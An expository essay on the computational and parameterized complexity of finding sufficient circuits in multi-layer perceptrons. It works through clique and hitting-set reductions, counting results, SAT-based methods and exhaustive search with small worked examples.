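# Parameterized complexity of circuit discovery: which bounds make interpretability queries tractable

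## Circuit queries and how their difficulty is measured

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It rests on the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a network may carry out each of its capabilities with a small part of itself. Such a part is called a circuit, and it consists of some of the network's neurons and the connections among them. Finding the circuit behind a behaviour gives researchers a far shorter description of that behaviour than the full network does, and shows them where to intervene.

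Searching for circuits by hand is laborious, so researchers have built automated methods. These are heuristics, which often work but carry no guarantee, and their results have been mixed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, collect reports of heuristics that disagree with one another and of circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour they supposedly explain. The heuristics may just be immature, or there may be no fast procedure that works in general, in which case better engineering can only partly solve the problem. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, offers a way to tell. Parameterized complexity, a branch of this theory, relates that time to particular features of the problem, so it can show whether, say, a shallow network or a small circuit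 makes the search fast.

Ramaswamy analysed a few circuit questions in 2019, but on abstract biological networks represented as general graphs. Adolfi and colleagues think this work cannot inform circuit discovery in artificial networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's first paper on artificial networks, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), came out of cognitive science and proved that basic circuit-finding queries are infeasible to answer even approximately. Their 2025 paper developed this into the first systematic study of such queries.

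### Networks and circuits

Nearly all the results concern the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network of successive layers in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result by zero. Formally, an MLP $M$ consists of weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and bias vectors $b_1, \dots, b_L$, all with rational entries. Given an input vector $x$, set $h_0 = x$ and compute, layer by layer,

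$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1} W_i + b_i).$$

In every layer but the last, $f_i$ applies $\max(0, z)$ to each entry. In the last layer, $f_L$ is a step function that turns each entry into 0 or 1. The output $M(x)$ is the final vector $h_L$.

Each entry of each $h_i$, including the inputs, is one neuron, and the size $|M|$ is the number of neurons. Connections run only between neighbouring layers. In the proofs, depth includes the input and output layers, so a network with two hidden layers has depth 4. Because the output is stepped, a "behaviour" here is a 0 or 1, which a circuit either reproduces or doesn't.

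Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, contain MLPs as components. Adolfi and colleagues therefore argue that their findings about MLPs are relevant to any attempt to find circuits in transformers neuron by neuron. They treat single neurons as the units of search, whereas much practical work uses larger blocks.

A circuit $C$ consists of a subset of the neurons of $M$ and every connection of $M$ between them. Running $C$ means applying the same formula with the missing neurons contributing nothing. A *sufficient circuit* is one that gives the same output as the whole network. It must retain all the input and output neurons, since otherwise its output on $x$ would not be comparable with the network's, so only the hidden neurons can be chosen.

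A toy network with five neurons illustrates most of the cases. It has one input neuron, three hidden neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$, and one output neuron. The input connects to $p$ and $q$ with weight 1 and to $r$ with weight 2. All three connect to the output with weight 1, the hidden biases are zero, and the output bias is −1. On the input $x = 1$, the hidden values are 1, 1 and 2, so the output neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3, which the step function maps to 1. If $p$ and $q$ are deleted, the output neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1, which also maps to 1, so the three remaining neurons are a sufficient circuit.

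If we instead keep $p$ as the only hidden neuron, the output neuron computes exactly 0, so the result depends on where the step function sends 0. Adolfi and colleagues' general definition of an MLP sends 0 to 1, but their definition of the sufficient-circuit problems sends it to 0. Their proofs about sufficient circuits need the second version, under which $p$ alone is not enough.

### The basic query and its variants

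The central query is Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit. Given a network $M$, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$ no larger than $|M|$, the task is to return a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons with $C(x) = M(x)$, or to report that none exists. Without the bound $u$, the entire network would always be a correct but useless answer. In the toy network with $x = 1$, a circuit exists for $u = 3$ but not for $u = 2$, because only the input and output neurons are left, nothing connects them, and the output neuron computes −1.

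The task has several versions, which differ in their required output. The decision version requires only a yes or no, the search version a circuit, the optimization version a circuit of the smallest possible size, and the counting version the number of circuits that qualify.

The query is *local* because it concerns one given input, or a finite list of them such as a test set. A *global* query requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input. Suppose the toy network receives $x = 0$. All hidden values and the output are then 0. The circuit with no hidden neurons also outputs 0, so it is locally sufficient for $x = 0$, but it does not explain the network, because it gives the wrong output on $x = 1$. With 30 input neurons, each 0 or 1, a global circuit must match the network on more than a billion inputs. Global sufficiency is therefore formally harder (it is complete for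 the class Sigma-2, which most theorists believe lies above NP). Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why researchers find circuits that look faithful on their test data but are not faithful elsewhere.

A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller subset of its own neurons is sufficient, and it has minimum size if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network is smaller. In the toy network on $x = 1$, if we keep $p$ and $q$ and drop $r$, the output neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is correct. Dropping either $p$ or $q$ as well gives 0, which is wrong. This four-neuron circuit is therefore minimal, but it does not have minimum size because the circuit through $r$ has only three neurons. A procedure that deletes neurons one at a time, for as long as the output stays the same, ends at the four-neuron circuit if it tries $r$ first. Further deletions cannot reveal the smaller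 circuit, because $r$ has already been removed.

### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

The obvious way to answer the basic query is to test every subset of the hidden neurons. With 100 hidden neurons, there are $2^{100}$ subsets, about $10^{30}$. Testing each one is easy by comparison, since it only requires deleting the other hidden neurons, running the remaining network on $x$, and checking the output.

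The class NP includes problems that have an enormous number of candidate solutions, each quick to check. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps on an instance of size $n$ is at most proportional to $n^c$ for some constant $c$. P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm, and NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. For the basic query, the evidence is the circuit. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists are convinced that NP contains other problems too, but nobody has proved it.

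Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B therefore yields a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

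Two NP-complete problems about graphs (points, some of which are joined by lines) are enough to show what this classification misses.

- *Vertex cover.* Given a graph and a number $k$, are there $k$ points such that every line has at least one of them as an end?
- *Clique.* Given a graph and a number $k$, are there $k$ points every two of which are joined by a line?

Clique and vertex cover reduce to each other in a single step. The complement of a graph has the same points and a line exactly where the original has none. If $k$ of the graph's $n$ points form a clique, the complement has no line between any two of them, so every line of the complement has an end among the other $n - k$ points, which therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, if $n - k$ points form a vertex cover of the complement, the remaining $k$ points form a clique in the original. The two problems are therefore equally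 hard by the standard of NP-hardness.

### Confining the cost to a parameter

In practice, their difficulty differs greatly when $k$ is small. An algorithm for vertex cover can pick any line with no chosen end and try each of its two ends, since one of them must be in the cover. It repeats this step in each branch, making at most $k$ choices, so there are at most $2^k$ branches, each requiring a modest amount of work. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* gives the total as $2^k$ times a polynomial in $n$.

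For clique no comparable trick has turned up. One can go through all sets of $k$ points, which takes a number of steps on the order of $n^k$. Take $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, and suppose for simplicity that the polynomial for vertex cover is just $n$:

| | Steps at $n = 1{,}000$ | Time at a billion steps a second | Effect of doubling $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^k \cdot n$ | about 1 million | a millisecond | twice as long |
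| $n^k$ | $10^{30}$ | about 30 trillion years | 1,024 times as long |

The figure of $n^k$ overstates the search, because the order of the points doesn't matter. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ distinct ten-point sets, which would still take some eight million years to check. Fast matrix multiplication shortens the search too. When $k$ is divisible by 3, it can find a clique in about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, according to *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), where $\omega$ is a constant that measures how fast matrices can be multiplied. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that the best current bound on $\omega$ is 9/4, which lowers the exponent from $k$ to $3k/4$. For $k = 9$ and a thousand points, that means roughly $10^{20}$ steps instead of $10^{27}$, but the exponent still grows with $k$.

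Parameterized complexity makes this difference its main subject. A *parameter* is a numerical feature of an instance, such as $k$ here or the depth of a network, whose effect on the running time one studies apart from the overall size $n$. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT, with respect to $k$ if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k) \cdot n^c,$$

where $f$ may be any computable function, however steep, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $k$. Vertex cover is FPT. The weaker class XP admits running times of the form $n^{g(k)}$, which are polynomial for each fixed $k$ but with an exponent that grows as $k$ does. Clique is in XP. So is the basic circuit query with respect to $u$, for the same dull reason: a network of $n$ neurons has at most about $n^u$ circuits of $u$ neurons, and one can test them all.

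To argue that a problem is not FPT, theorists again use reductions, but these must also keep the new parameter below some function of the old parameter alone. The complement trick breaks this condition. It turns a search for a clique of 10 points among 1,000 into a search for a vertex cover of 990 points, for which the branching algorithm would need $2^{990}$ branches. A reduction can therefore be good evidence that a problem is NP-hard without being evidence that it is not FPT.

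W[1] can be defined as the class of all problems that reduce to clique under this stricter rule, with the requested clique size as the parameter. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if every problem in W[1] reduces to it under the same rule, and in practice one shows this by reducing clique to it. If FPT and W[1] differ, no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

*Para-NP-hard* problems stay NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at some constant. The standard example is colouring the points of a graph so that no two joined points share a colour, with the number of colours as the parameter. This is already NP-hard with three colours, so keeping the number of colours small does not make the problem tractable. By contrast, finding a clique of three points takes only about $n^3$ steps, by checking all triples. If a circuit query is only W[1]-hard in some quantity, it may still be feasible when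 that quantity is very small, while para-NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed bound above a certain constant (unless P = NP).

### The unproved assumptions

These hardness results are all conditional. NP-hardness implies intractability only if P differs from NP, and W[1]-hardness only if FPT differs from W[1]. The second assumption is stronger, because if P equalled NP, clique would have a polynomial-time algorithm and W[1] would equal FPT.

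Conditional results are worth rechecking because AI systems settled a string of open problems in theoretical computer science in 2026. At the end of November, both assumptions had been neither proved nor refuted. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, described P versus NP as unsettled on 28 November and reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. The result does not settle P versus NP, but it points toward the answer most people expected.

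FPT ≠ W[1] has had a rougher autumn. One reason to believe it was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture from 1999 about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. Under ETH every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables, and FPT ≠ W[1] follows. ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and, independently, Anthropic produced algorithms that run in time

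$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

which is only slightly faster than exponential, but enough.

Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that refuting ETH does not refute the statements that followed from it. Molter explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to the statement that FPT differs from M[1], a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so M[1] equals FPT. Whether all of W[1] equals FPT is still open. A proof that M[1] equals W[1] would refute the assumption that FPT differs from W[1].

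*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* lists two other well-known conjectures refuted this year, about triples of numbers that sum to zero and about shortest paths, and adds a fourth refutation of its own. All of these conjectures were about the exact exponent in a running time. FPT ≠ W[1] is a coarser claim, since refuting it would require a clique algorithm whose exponent does not grow with $k$, and none of the new algorithms comes close to that. But much of the case for FPT ≠ W[1] is that many capable people have looked for such an algorithm and failed, and this year's refutations somewhat weaken that kind of evidence.

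The loss of ETH weakens the running-time bounds that can be drawn from hardness results about circuits. Under ETH, no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, so the exponent must grow in proportion to $k$ (Computational Complexity). FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that the exponent cannot stay constant, so a clique algorithm that took $n^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps would be consistent with that assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the bounds that rested on ETH survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990. W[1]-hardness never relied on ETH, so results that rest on it are unaffected.

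Hardness results also describe the worst case. An NP-hard query has no algorithm that is fast on every network, but trained networks may be among the easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about which instances come up in practice, which seems fair. They also suggest, based on experiments, that it captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty, which seems too strong. In the experiments they cite, heuristics return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits, but weak heuristics could do that even on easy instances. They concede elsewhere that real networks could have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

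### The quantities under study

For circuit queries, Adolfi and colleagues use seven quantities rather than a single $k$, and measure each in both the given network and the requested circuit. The table lists the quantities with their values in the toy network above and in its smallest sufficient circuit on $x = 1$.

| Quantity | Toy network | Smallest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (number of layers) | 3 | 3 |
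| Width (most neurons in any layer) | 3 | 1 |
| Total neurons | 5 | 3 |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 2 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | 1 | 1 |

A value for the circuit can never exceed the corresponding value for the network. A bound on the network's depth therefore also bounds the circuit's depth, but the reverse is not true. According to the circuit hypothesis, enormous networks might contain small circuits, in which case the values in the right-hand column would be small. The quantities within a column are also related. The total number of neurons is at most depth times width, so a network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons.

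Fourteen quantities give more than sixteen thousand possible combinations, too many to prove a separate theorem for each. Two rules extend a result for one combination to others. First, if a query is FPT when parameterized by some set of quantities, it is also FPT for every larger set that contains it. For example, a running time of $f(\text{depth}) \cdot n^c$ also has the form $g(\text{depth}, \text{width}) \cdot n^c$, where $g$ does not depend on width. It follows that if a query is not FPT for some set, it is not FPT for any subset of it.

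Positive results are therefore most informative when they bound few quantities, and negative results when they hold with many bounded at once. Hardness with few quantities bounded does not imply hardness with more bounded, nor does tractability with many bounded imply tractability with fewer. For example, a query can be hard with respect to depth alone and width alone, yet tractable when both are small.

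Adolfi and colleagues prove that the basic query is W[1]-hard when twelve of the fourteen quantities are bounded together, all except the width and the total size of the given network. By the second rule, this theorem covers all 4,095 nonempty subsets of the twelve, including depth alone and circuit size alone.

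## Why shallow networks and small circuits do not make the search easy

A search can be easy even when there are a vast number of candidates. A graph can have exponentially many spanning trees, for example, but a fast algorithm finds one with the lowest total weight. To show that circuit search has no comparable shortcut, Adolfi and colleagues reduce the clique problem to the basic query. They turn any graph into a network whose small sufficient circuits correspond exactly to the graph's cliques. The network has only four layers, and the size of the circuit depends only on the size of the clique.

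### From a graph to a network

Suppose we want to know whether a graph contains a clique of $k$ vertices. The network for this question has four layers.

1. The input layer has a single neuron with bias 0, which receives the value 1.
2. The second layer has one neuron for each point of the graph, with bias 0. The input neuron connects to each of them with weight 1.
3. The third layer has one neuron for each line, with bias −1. The neurons for the line's two ends connect to it with weight 1, and all other point neurons with weight 0.
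4. The output layer has a single neuron with bias $-(k(k-1)/2 - 1)$. Every line neuron connects to it with weight 1.

A line neuron works as an AND gate. If both of its ends are present, it computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and if one is missing, it computes 1 − 1 = 0. The output neuron works as a counter. A clique of $k$ points contains $k(k-1)/2$ lines, and the bias subtracts one less than that, so the output is 1 only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ line neurons are active. The size bound for the circuit is

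$$u = \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2,$$

which leaves room for the point neurons and line neurons of one clique, plus the input and output neurons.

One example is a house drawn as a square with a triangular roof. The peak is A, the upper corners of the square are B and C, and the lower corners are D and E. The lines are AB, AC, BC, BD, CE and DE, and the only triangle is ABC. The five points and six lines give a network of 13 neurons. For $k = 3$, the output bias is −2 and the size bound is 8, so the question is whether 8 of the 13 neurons suffice.

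| | Full network | Triangle circuit | A failing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons kept | all five | A, B, C | B, D, E |
| Line neurons kept | all six | AB, AC, BC | BD, DE, CE |
| Values of the line neurons | 1 each | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Output neuron computes | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Output after the step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total neurons | 13 | 8 | 8 |

The last choice fails because CE has lost one of its ends, C, and so stays at 0.

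Larger sufficient circuits are easier to find. Of the 2,048 ways to choose among the 11 hidden neurons, 126 give a sufficient circuit, but only the triangle circuit has as few as eight neurons. Twenty of the 126 are minimal, one for each choice of three lines together with their ends. Apart from the triangle, any three lines have four or five different ends, so the other 19 minimal circuits have nine or ten neurons. As in the toy network, deleting neurons one at a time can end at any of the twenty, depending on the order.

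### Why a small enough circuit must be a clique

The reduction works only if the two questions have the same answer on every graph. One direction is immediate. If the graph has a clique of $k$ points, we keep its point neurons and line neurons, and the output neuron computes exactly 1. This circuit has exactly $u$ neurons.

For the other direction, suppose some circuit of at most $u$ neurons outputs 1. At least $k(k-1)/2$ of its line neurons must be active, and each of these needs the point neurons at both of its ends. Fewer than $k$ points have fewer than $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the circuit must contain at least $k$ point neurons. These minimum counts, plus the input and output neurons, already total $u$, so the circuit has exactly $k$ point neurons and $k(k-1)/2$ line neurons that run between them. Every two of these points therefore have a line between them, so the points form a clique.

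If a graph has fewer than $k(k-1)/2$ lines, its network outputs 0, and a circuit without hidden neurons matches it. Such a graph cannot contain the clique, so one can answer "no" without building the network. With the current output bias, the step function also has to send 0 to 0. Otherwise, as the failing choice in the table shows, two active lines would be enough for a triangle. Lowering the output bias by 1 fixes this, so the hardness does not depend on how the step function treats 0.

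On input 0, every neuron in this network outputs 0, and so does every neuron in any of its circuits. A circuit that is sufficient on input 1 is therefore sufficient on both possible inputs, so the global query is also NP-hard by the same construction.

### Which quantities stay small

For $k$ of at least 3, the fourteen quantities take these values in the construction:

| Quantity | Given network | Requested circuit |
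|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4 | 4 |
| Input neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Output neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
| Largest bias, ignoring sign | $k(k-1)/2 - 1$ | $k(k-1)/2 - 1$ |
| Width | points or lines, whichever are more | $k(k-1)/2$ |
| Total neurons | points + lines + 2 | $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ |

Every entry in the first four rows is a constant, so the query is NP-hard even on networks with four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 1. It is therefore para-NP-hard with respect to depth, inputs, outputs and weights together, and so also with respect to depth alone. The query stays NP-hard under any depth limit of four layers or more.

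The local query is easy for some networks with fewer than four layers, such as those with one hidden layer and one output neuron. On a given input, each hidden neuron in such a network adds a fixed amount to the output neuron, whatever else the circuit contains, so one can sort the hidden neurons by this amount and keep the most useful ones. A second hidden layer removes this independence, because the value of a line neuron depends on which point neurons remain in the circuit.

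The search is NP-hard even with one hidden layer if the network has many output neurons. In the reduction, each hidden neuron stands for an object and each output neuron for a set, with a connection of weight 1 wherever the set contains the object, and all biases are zero. If every hidden neuron has the value 1, all outputs stay at 1 only if the circuit keeps at least one object from every set. Finding the fewest objects that satisfy this condition is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete.

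Bounding depth also does little to make related problems tractable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concerns the verification of networks with the same activation function, for example whether any input makes the output positive. Under standard assumptions, this problem is not FPT with respect to the number of layers, even when the number of inputs is constant, nor with respect to the number of inputs, even when the number of layers is constant. The difficulty in verification is finding an input, whereas in the local circuit query the input is given and the difficulty is finding a subset of neurons.

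In the construction, the circuit's size and width and the biases depend only on $k$, as the stricter kind of reduction requires. If some algorithm answered the query in time $f(u) \cdot n^c$, we could substitute the formula for $u$ in terms of $k$ and find cliques in time $g(k) \cdot n^c$ for some function $g$, and FPT would equal W[1]. The same argument works if $f$ may depend on all twelve quantities that stay small, which gives the theorem stated earlier.

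In the table, only the width and total size of the given network grow with the graph. If the total size is small, one can test every subset. The construction does not show whether the search is hard for narrow networks with many layers, because the networks it produces are wide.

### What a bound on circuit size does buy

The hardness result for circuit size is weaker than the one for depth. Testing every subset of at most $u$ neurons puts the local query in XP when circuit size is the parameter, so the query cannot be para-NP-hard in that parameter unless P = NP.

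Exhaustive search is slow even for tiny circuits. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ subsets of 8. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 750 years. Doubling the number of hidden neurons to 2,000 multiplies the number of subsets by about 260. Doubling the circuit size to 16 neurons instead gives about $4 \times 10^{34}$ subsets.

These figures are for brute force, and W[1]-hardness does not imply that brute force is the best method. In the constructed networks, it is far faster to try every set of $k$ points and check the lines between them. For $k = 10$, the size bound is 57 neurons, 55 of them hidden. A dense graph with 1,000 points has close to half a million lines, so a brute-force search would cover about $10^{240}$ subsets of 55 hidden neurons. Searching over sets of ten points reduces this to the $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets in the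 earlier clique example.

Since $u$ grows roughly as $k^2/2$, this better search has an exponent of about $\sqrt{2u}$. Similar gains over enumeration may be possible in other networks, but if FPT differs from W[1], no method that works on every network can be fixed-parameter tractable in $u$.

### Counting circuits

Before running a heuristic search, it helps to know whether the network contains many good circuits or only a few, so Adolfi and colleagues study the counting version of the query. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. The hardest of these are probably much harder than NP-complete problems, since a fast algorithm for one of them could be used to solve everything in NP and in the classes built on top of it, including Sigma-2. #W[1] is the counting counterpart of W[1].

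The clique construction also applies to counting, because it preserves the number of solutions. Cliques of $k$ points correspond one-to-one with circuits within the size bound $u$. No sufficient circuit has fewer than $u$ neurons, so the count is the same whether we include all circuits of at most $u$ neurons, only those of exactly $u$ neurons, or only the minimal ones. Counting cliques is #P-hard, and #W[1]-hard with respect to $k$. Counting circuits is therefore #P-complete for the local query, and #W[1]-hard even when the same twelve quantities are bounded.

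Without a size bound, the minimal circuits of this network are easy to count, because there is one for every choice of $k(k-1)/2$ lines. Adolfi and colleagues use another construction, in which minimal circuits correspond to minimal vertex covers, to conclude that counting minimal circuits of any size is #P-complete. This correspondence holds only if every neuron in a circuit must still receive a connection from another neuron. Otherwise, one can delete all the neurons that stand for points without changing the output, because the network's NOT neurons have bias 1 and output 1 when nothing feeds into them. Adolfi and colleagues describe sufficient circuits as connected end to end, but the formal definition in their proofs omits this requirement. The clique construction avoids the problem because none of its neurons has a positive bias.

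These results are about exact counts. To find out only whether good circuits are common, one can draw random subsets of the hidden neurons and test each. In the house network, about 6 per cent of all subsets are sufficient, and a few hundred samples would show this. Among the subsets small enough to meet the size bound, only one in 1,486 is sufficient, and in a large network the share may be so small that sampling never finds any. If sampling finds none, a few small circuits may still exist, and deciding whether any do is the original hard query.

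In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit on the validation data and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last four layers, with three, three, three and one neurons, contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier part, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, had too many possible circuits to enumerate. But each of the 3,209 circuits remains valid when combined with the whole earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

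In these experiments a circuit may drop individual connections as well as neurons, so the counts are higher than they would be under the definition used here. The counts also include large circuits, and the house network shows that sufficient circuits can be common while small ones are rare. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models built on the wiring of real nervous systems, also describes sufficient circuits as generally non-unique and lists the number of distinct ones as an open question.

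Heuristics would find a circuit more easily if many existed for the same behaviour, but those circuits would potentially be competing explanations of it, as Adolfi and colleagues note. A researcher who found one quickly would then have to ask why it deserves more attention than the others.

### Are trained networks like this?

The network constructed for the house outputs 1 on the input 1 and 0 on the input 0, so its 13 neurons only copy the input. Nobody would train a network to do that, or design its wiring to encode a hard graph problem, so it is reasonable to ask why a theorem about such networks should matter to people who study real ones.

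Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights, despite a similar hardness result for much smaller ones. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all threshold units, can fit a given set of labelled examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not make every practical instance of training hard.

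I would not lean on that precedent too heavily.

 

A search for the smallest circuit fails if the network contains a smaller one than the search found. This is a far stricter requirement than the one for training, which succeeds if it finds any of the many sets of weights that fit well in a large network.

Adolfi and colleagues answer the objection that trained networks may be easier than the worst case by arguing that worst-case analysis shows which queries can be solved without additional assumptions. This does not establish that trained networks are hard, but anyone who expects them to be easier has to name a property that they have and the networks constructed in the hardness proofs lack. That property cannot be few layers, few inputs, small weights or the presence of a small circuit, because the constructed networks have all of these.

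The argument also does not depend on weights being exactly 0 or 1. If we set the output bias to $-(k(k-1)/2 - 1/2)$, a circuit with enough active lines computes at least 1/2, and a circuit with too few computes at most −1/2. If random changes to the weights, including those at 0, are tiny relative to the size of the network, they cannot push any circuit across the threshold. Each hard network therefore has a small neighbourhood of equally hard ones, though hard networks may still be very rare.

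A related problem is to find the smallest set of input features whose values determine a model's output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies this problem for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate small networks that each see only a few features. The problem is Sigma-2-hard in the worst case, as it is for neural networks in general, even if features interact only in groups of constant size. But it does become tractable when the pattern of interactions is sparse enough.

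For circuits, a practical way to look for favourable structure is to use a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments that make a logical formula true. Because the local query is in NP, one can translate it into such a formula. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this because SAT solvers often work reasonably well in practice, even though the problem they solve is NP-complete.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a similar idea on trained image classifiers. They look for *blocking sets*, groups of components such that any circuit containing none of them is unfaithful. A faithful circuit must therefore be a *hitting set*, meaning that it contains at least one component from each blocking set. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets. Their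 algorithm collects small blocking sets and uses a solver to find the smallest hitting set for those it has collected. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, so if the hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

The experiments used blocking sets of at most three components and required circuits to agree with the network, within a tolerance, over whole regions of inputs. In some runs, deleting components one at a time produced a circuit whose size matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. Some of the hitting sets also passed the faithfulness check. This was the slowest of the methods compared, and the networks were small benchmark models, most of them divided into convolutional filters rather than single neurons. But in the successful runs, a solver reached or certified an optimum, a task that the worst-case theorems show is intractable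 in general.

Adding neurons never breaks a sufficient circuit in the clique construction either, so that property cannot explain the success, but small blocking sets might. In the house network, deleting the neurons for B and C leaves DE as the only active line, so these two neurons form a blocking set. But in the network for a large, dense graph, the output stays at 1 until almost all the lines are gone, and deleting any three hidden neurons does not change it. Knowing the small blocking sets then does not help a solver choose which hidden neurons to keep. If trained networks typically have many small blocking sets, they differ from the constructed ones in a way that an algorithm can exploit. Researchers can test for this directly in each network.

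## Exhaustive search when the network or the searched region is small

The clique construction yields hard queries only in networks with many neurons. In a small network, trying every circuit works well. Adolfi and colleagues state as a theorem that the sufficient circuit query is FPT when the parameter is the total number of neurons, $n$. A network of $n$ neurons has at most $2^n$ circuits, and each is quick to test.

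The global query is FPT in $n$ as well. With $h$ hidden neurons and $i$ input neurons, exhaustive search compares $2^h$ candidate circuits with the network on $2^i$ Boolean inputs. This takes $2^{h+i}$ runs, which is still less than $2^n$. With 20 hidden neurons, the local query takes about a million runs. If the network also has 30 input neurons, the global query takes about $10^{15}$ runs.

Adolfi and colleagues also list both queries as FPT in depth and width together, but this is the same result restated, because depth times width bounds the total number of neurons. With $d$ layers of at most $w$ neurons, the search covers at most $2^{dw}$ circuits. Ten layers of ten neurons already allow about $10^{30}$ circuits. The argument needs both bounds. Bounding depth alone does not help, and if only width is bounded, the number of layers, and so the number of neurons, can still grow.

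This is a weak kind of tractability because the number of neurons cannot stay small in a large network the way a vertex cover can stay small in a large graph. A network of $n$ neurons has fewer than $n^2$ connections, so once $n is fixed, the input can grow only if the weights and biases have more digits. The theorem guarantees only that these extra digits slow each multiplication without adding circuits to search. Clique is also FPT in the number of vertices of the graph, but that result does not help solve it on large graphs.

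Each additional hidden neuron doubles the size of the search, so a machine a thousand times faster can search networks with only about ten more neurons. Hadad and colleagues consider this kind of enumeration intractable even for modestly sized networks, and search for blocking sets instead.

### Removing neurons from a chosen region

Exhaustive search is more useful for a question about redundancy, which engineers asked before interpretability researchers did. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) treats a network as a distributed system whose neurons can fail independently, and asks how many can fail without affecting the result. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi (2017) noted that testing all possible failures leads to a combinatorial explosion, and proved an upper bound on the expected error instead of searching. The bound grows exponentially with the depth of the layer where the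 failure occurs, and El Mhamdi acknowledges that it can look too pessimistic in the average case.

Adolfi and colleagues' version, *circuit robustness*, asks for an exact answer about part of the network. The query consists of a network $M$, an input $x$, a set $H$ of neurons and a number $k$ no larger than $|H|$, the number of neurons in $H$. The answer is "yes" if

$$(M \setminus H')(x) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| \le k,$$

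where $M \setminus H'$ is the network without the neurons in $H'$. All neurons outside $H$ stay in place, and those downstream of a deletion recompute their values.

In the toy network on $x = 1$, the hidden neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$ have the values 1, 1 and 2, and the output neuron subtracts 1 from their sum. Let $H$ contain all three. Deleting any one of them leaves a sum of at least 2, so the output stays at 1 and the answer for $k = 1$ is "yes". For $k = 2$ it is "no", because without $p$ and $r$ the output neuron computes 1 − 1 = 0. If $H$ contains only $p$ and $q$, the answer for $k = 2$ is "yes", because $r$ alone keeps the output at 1.

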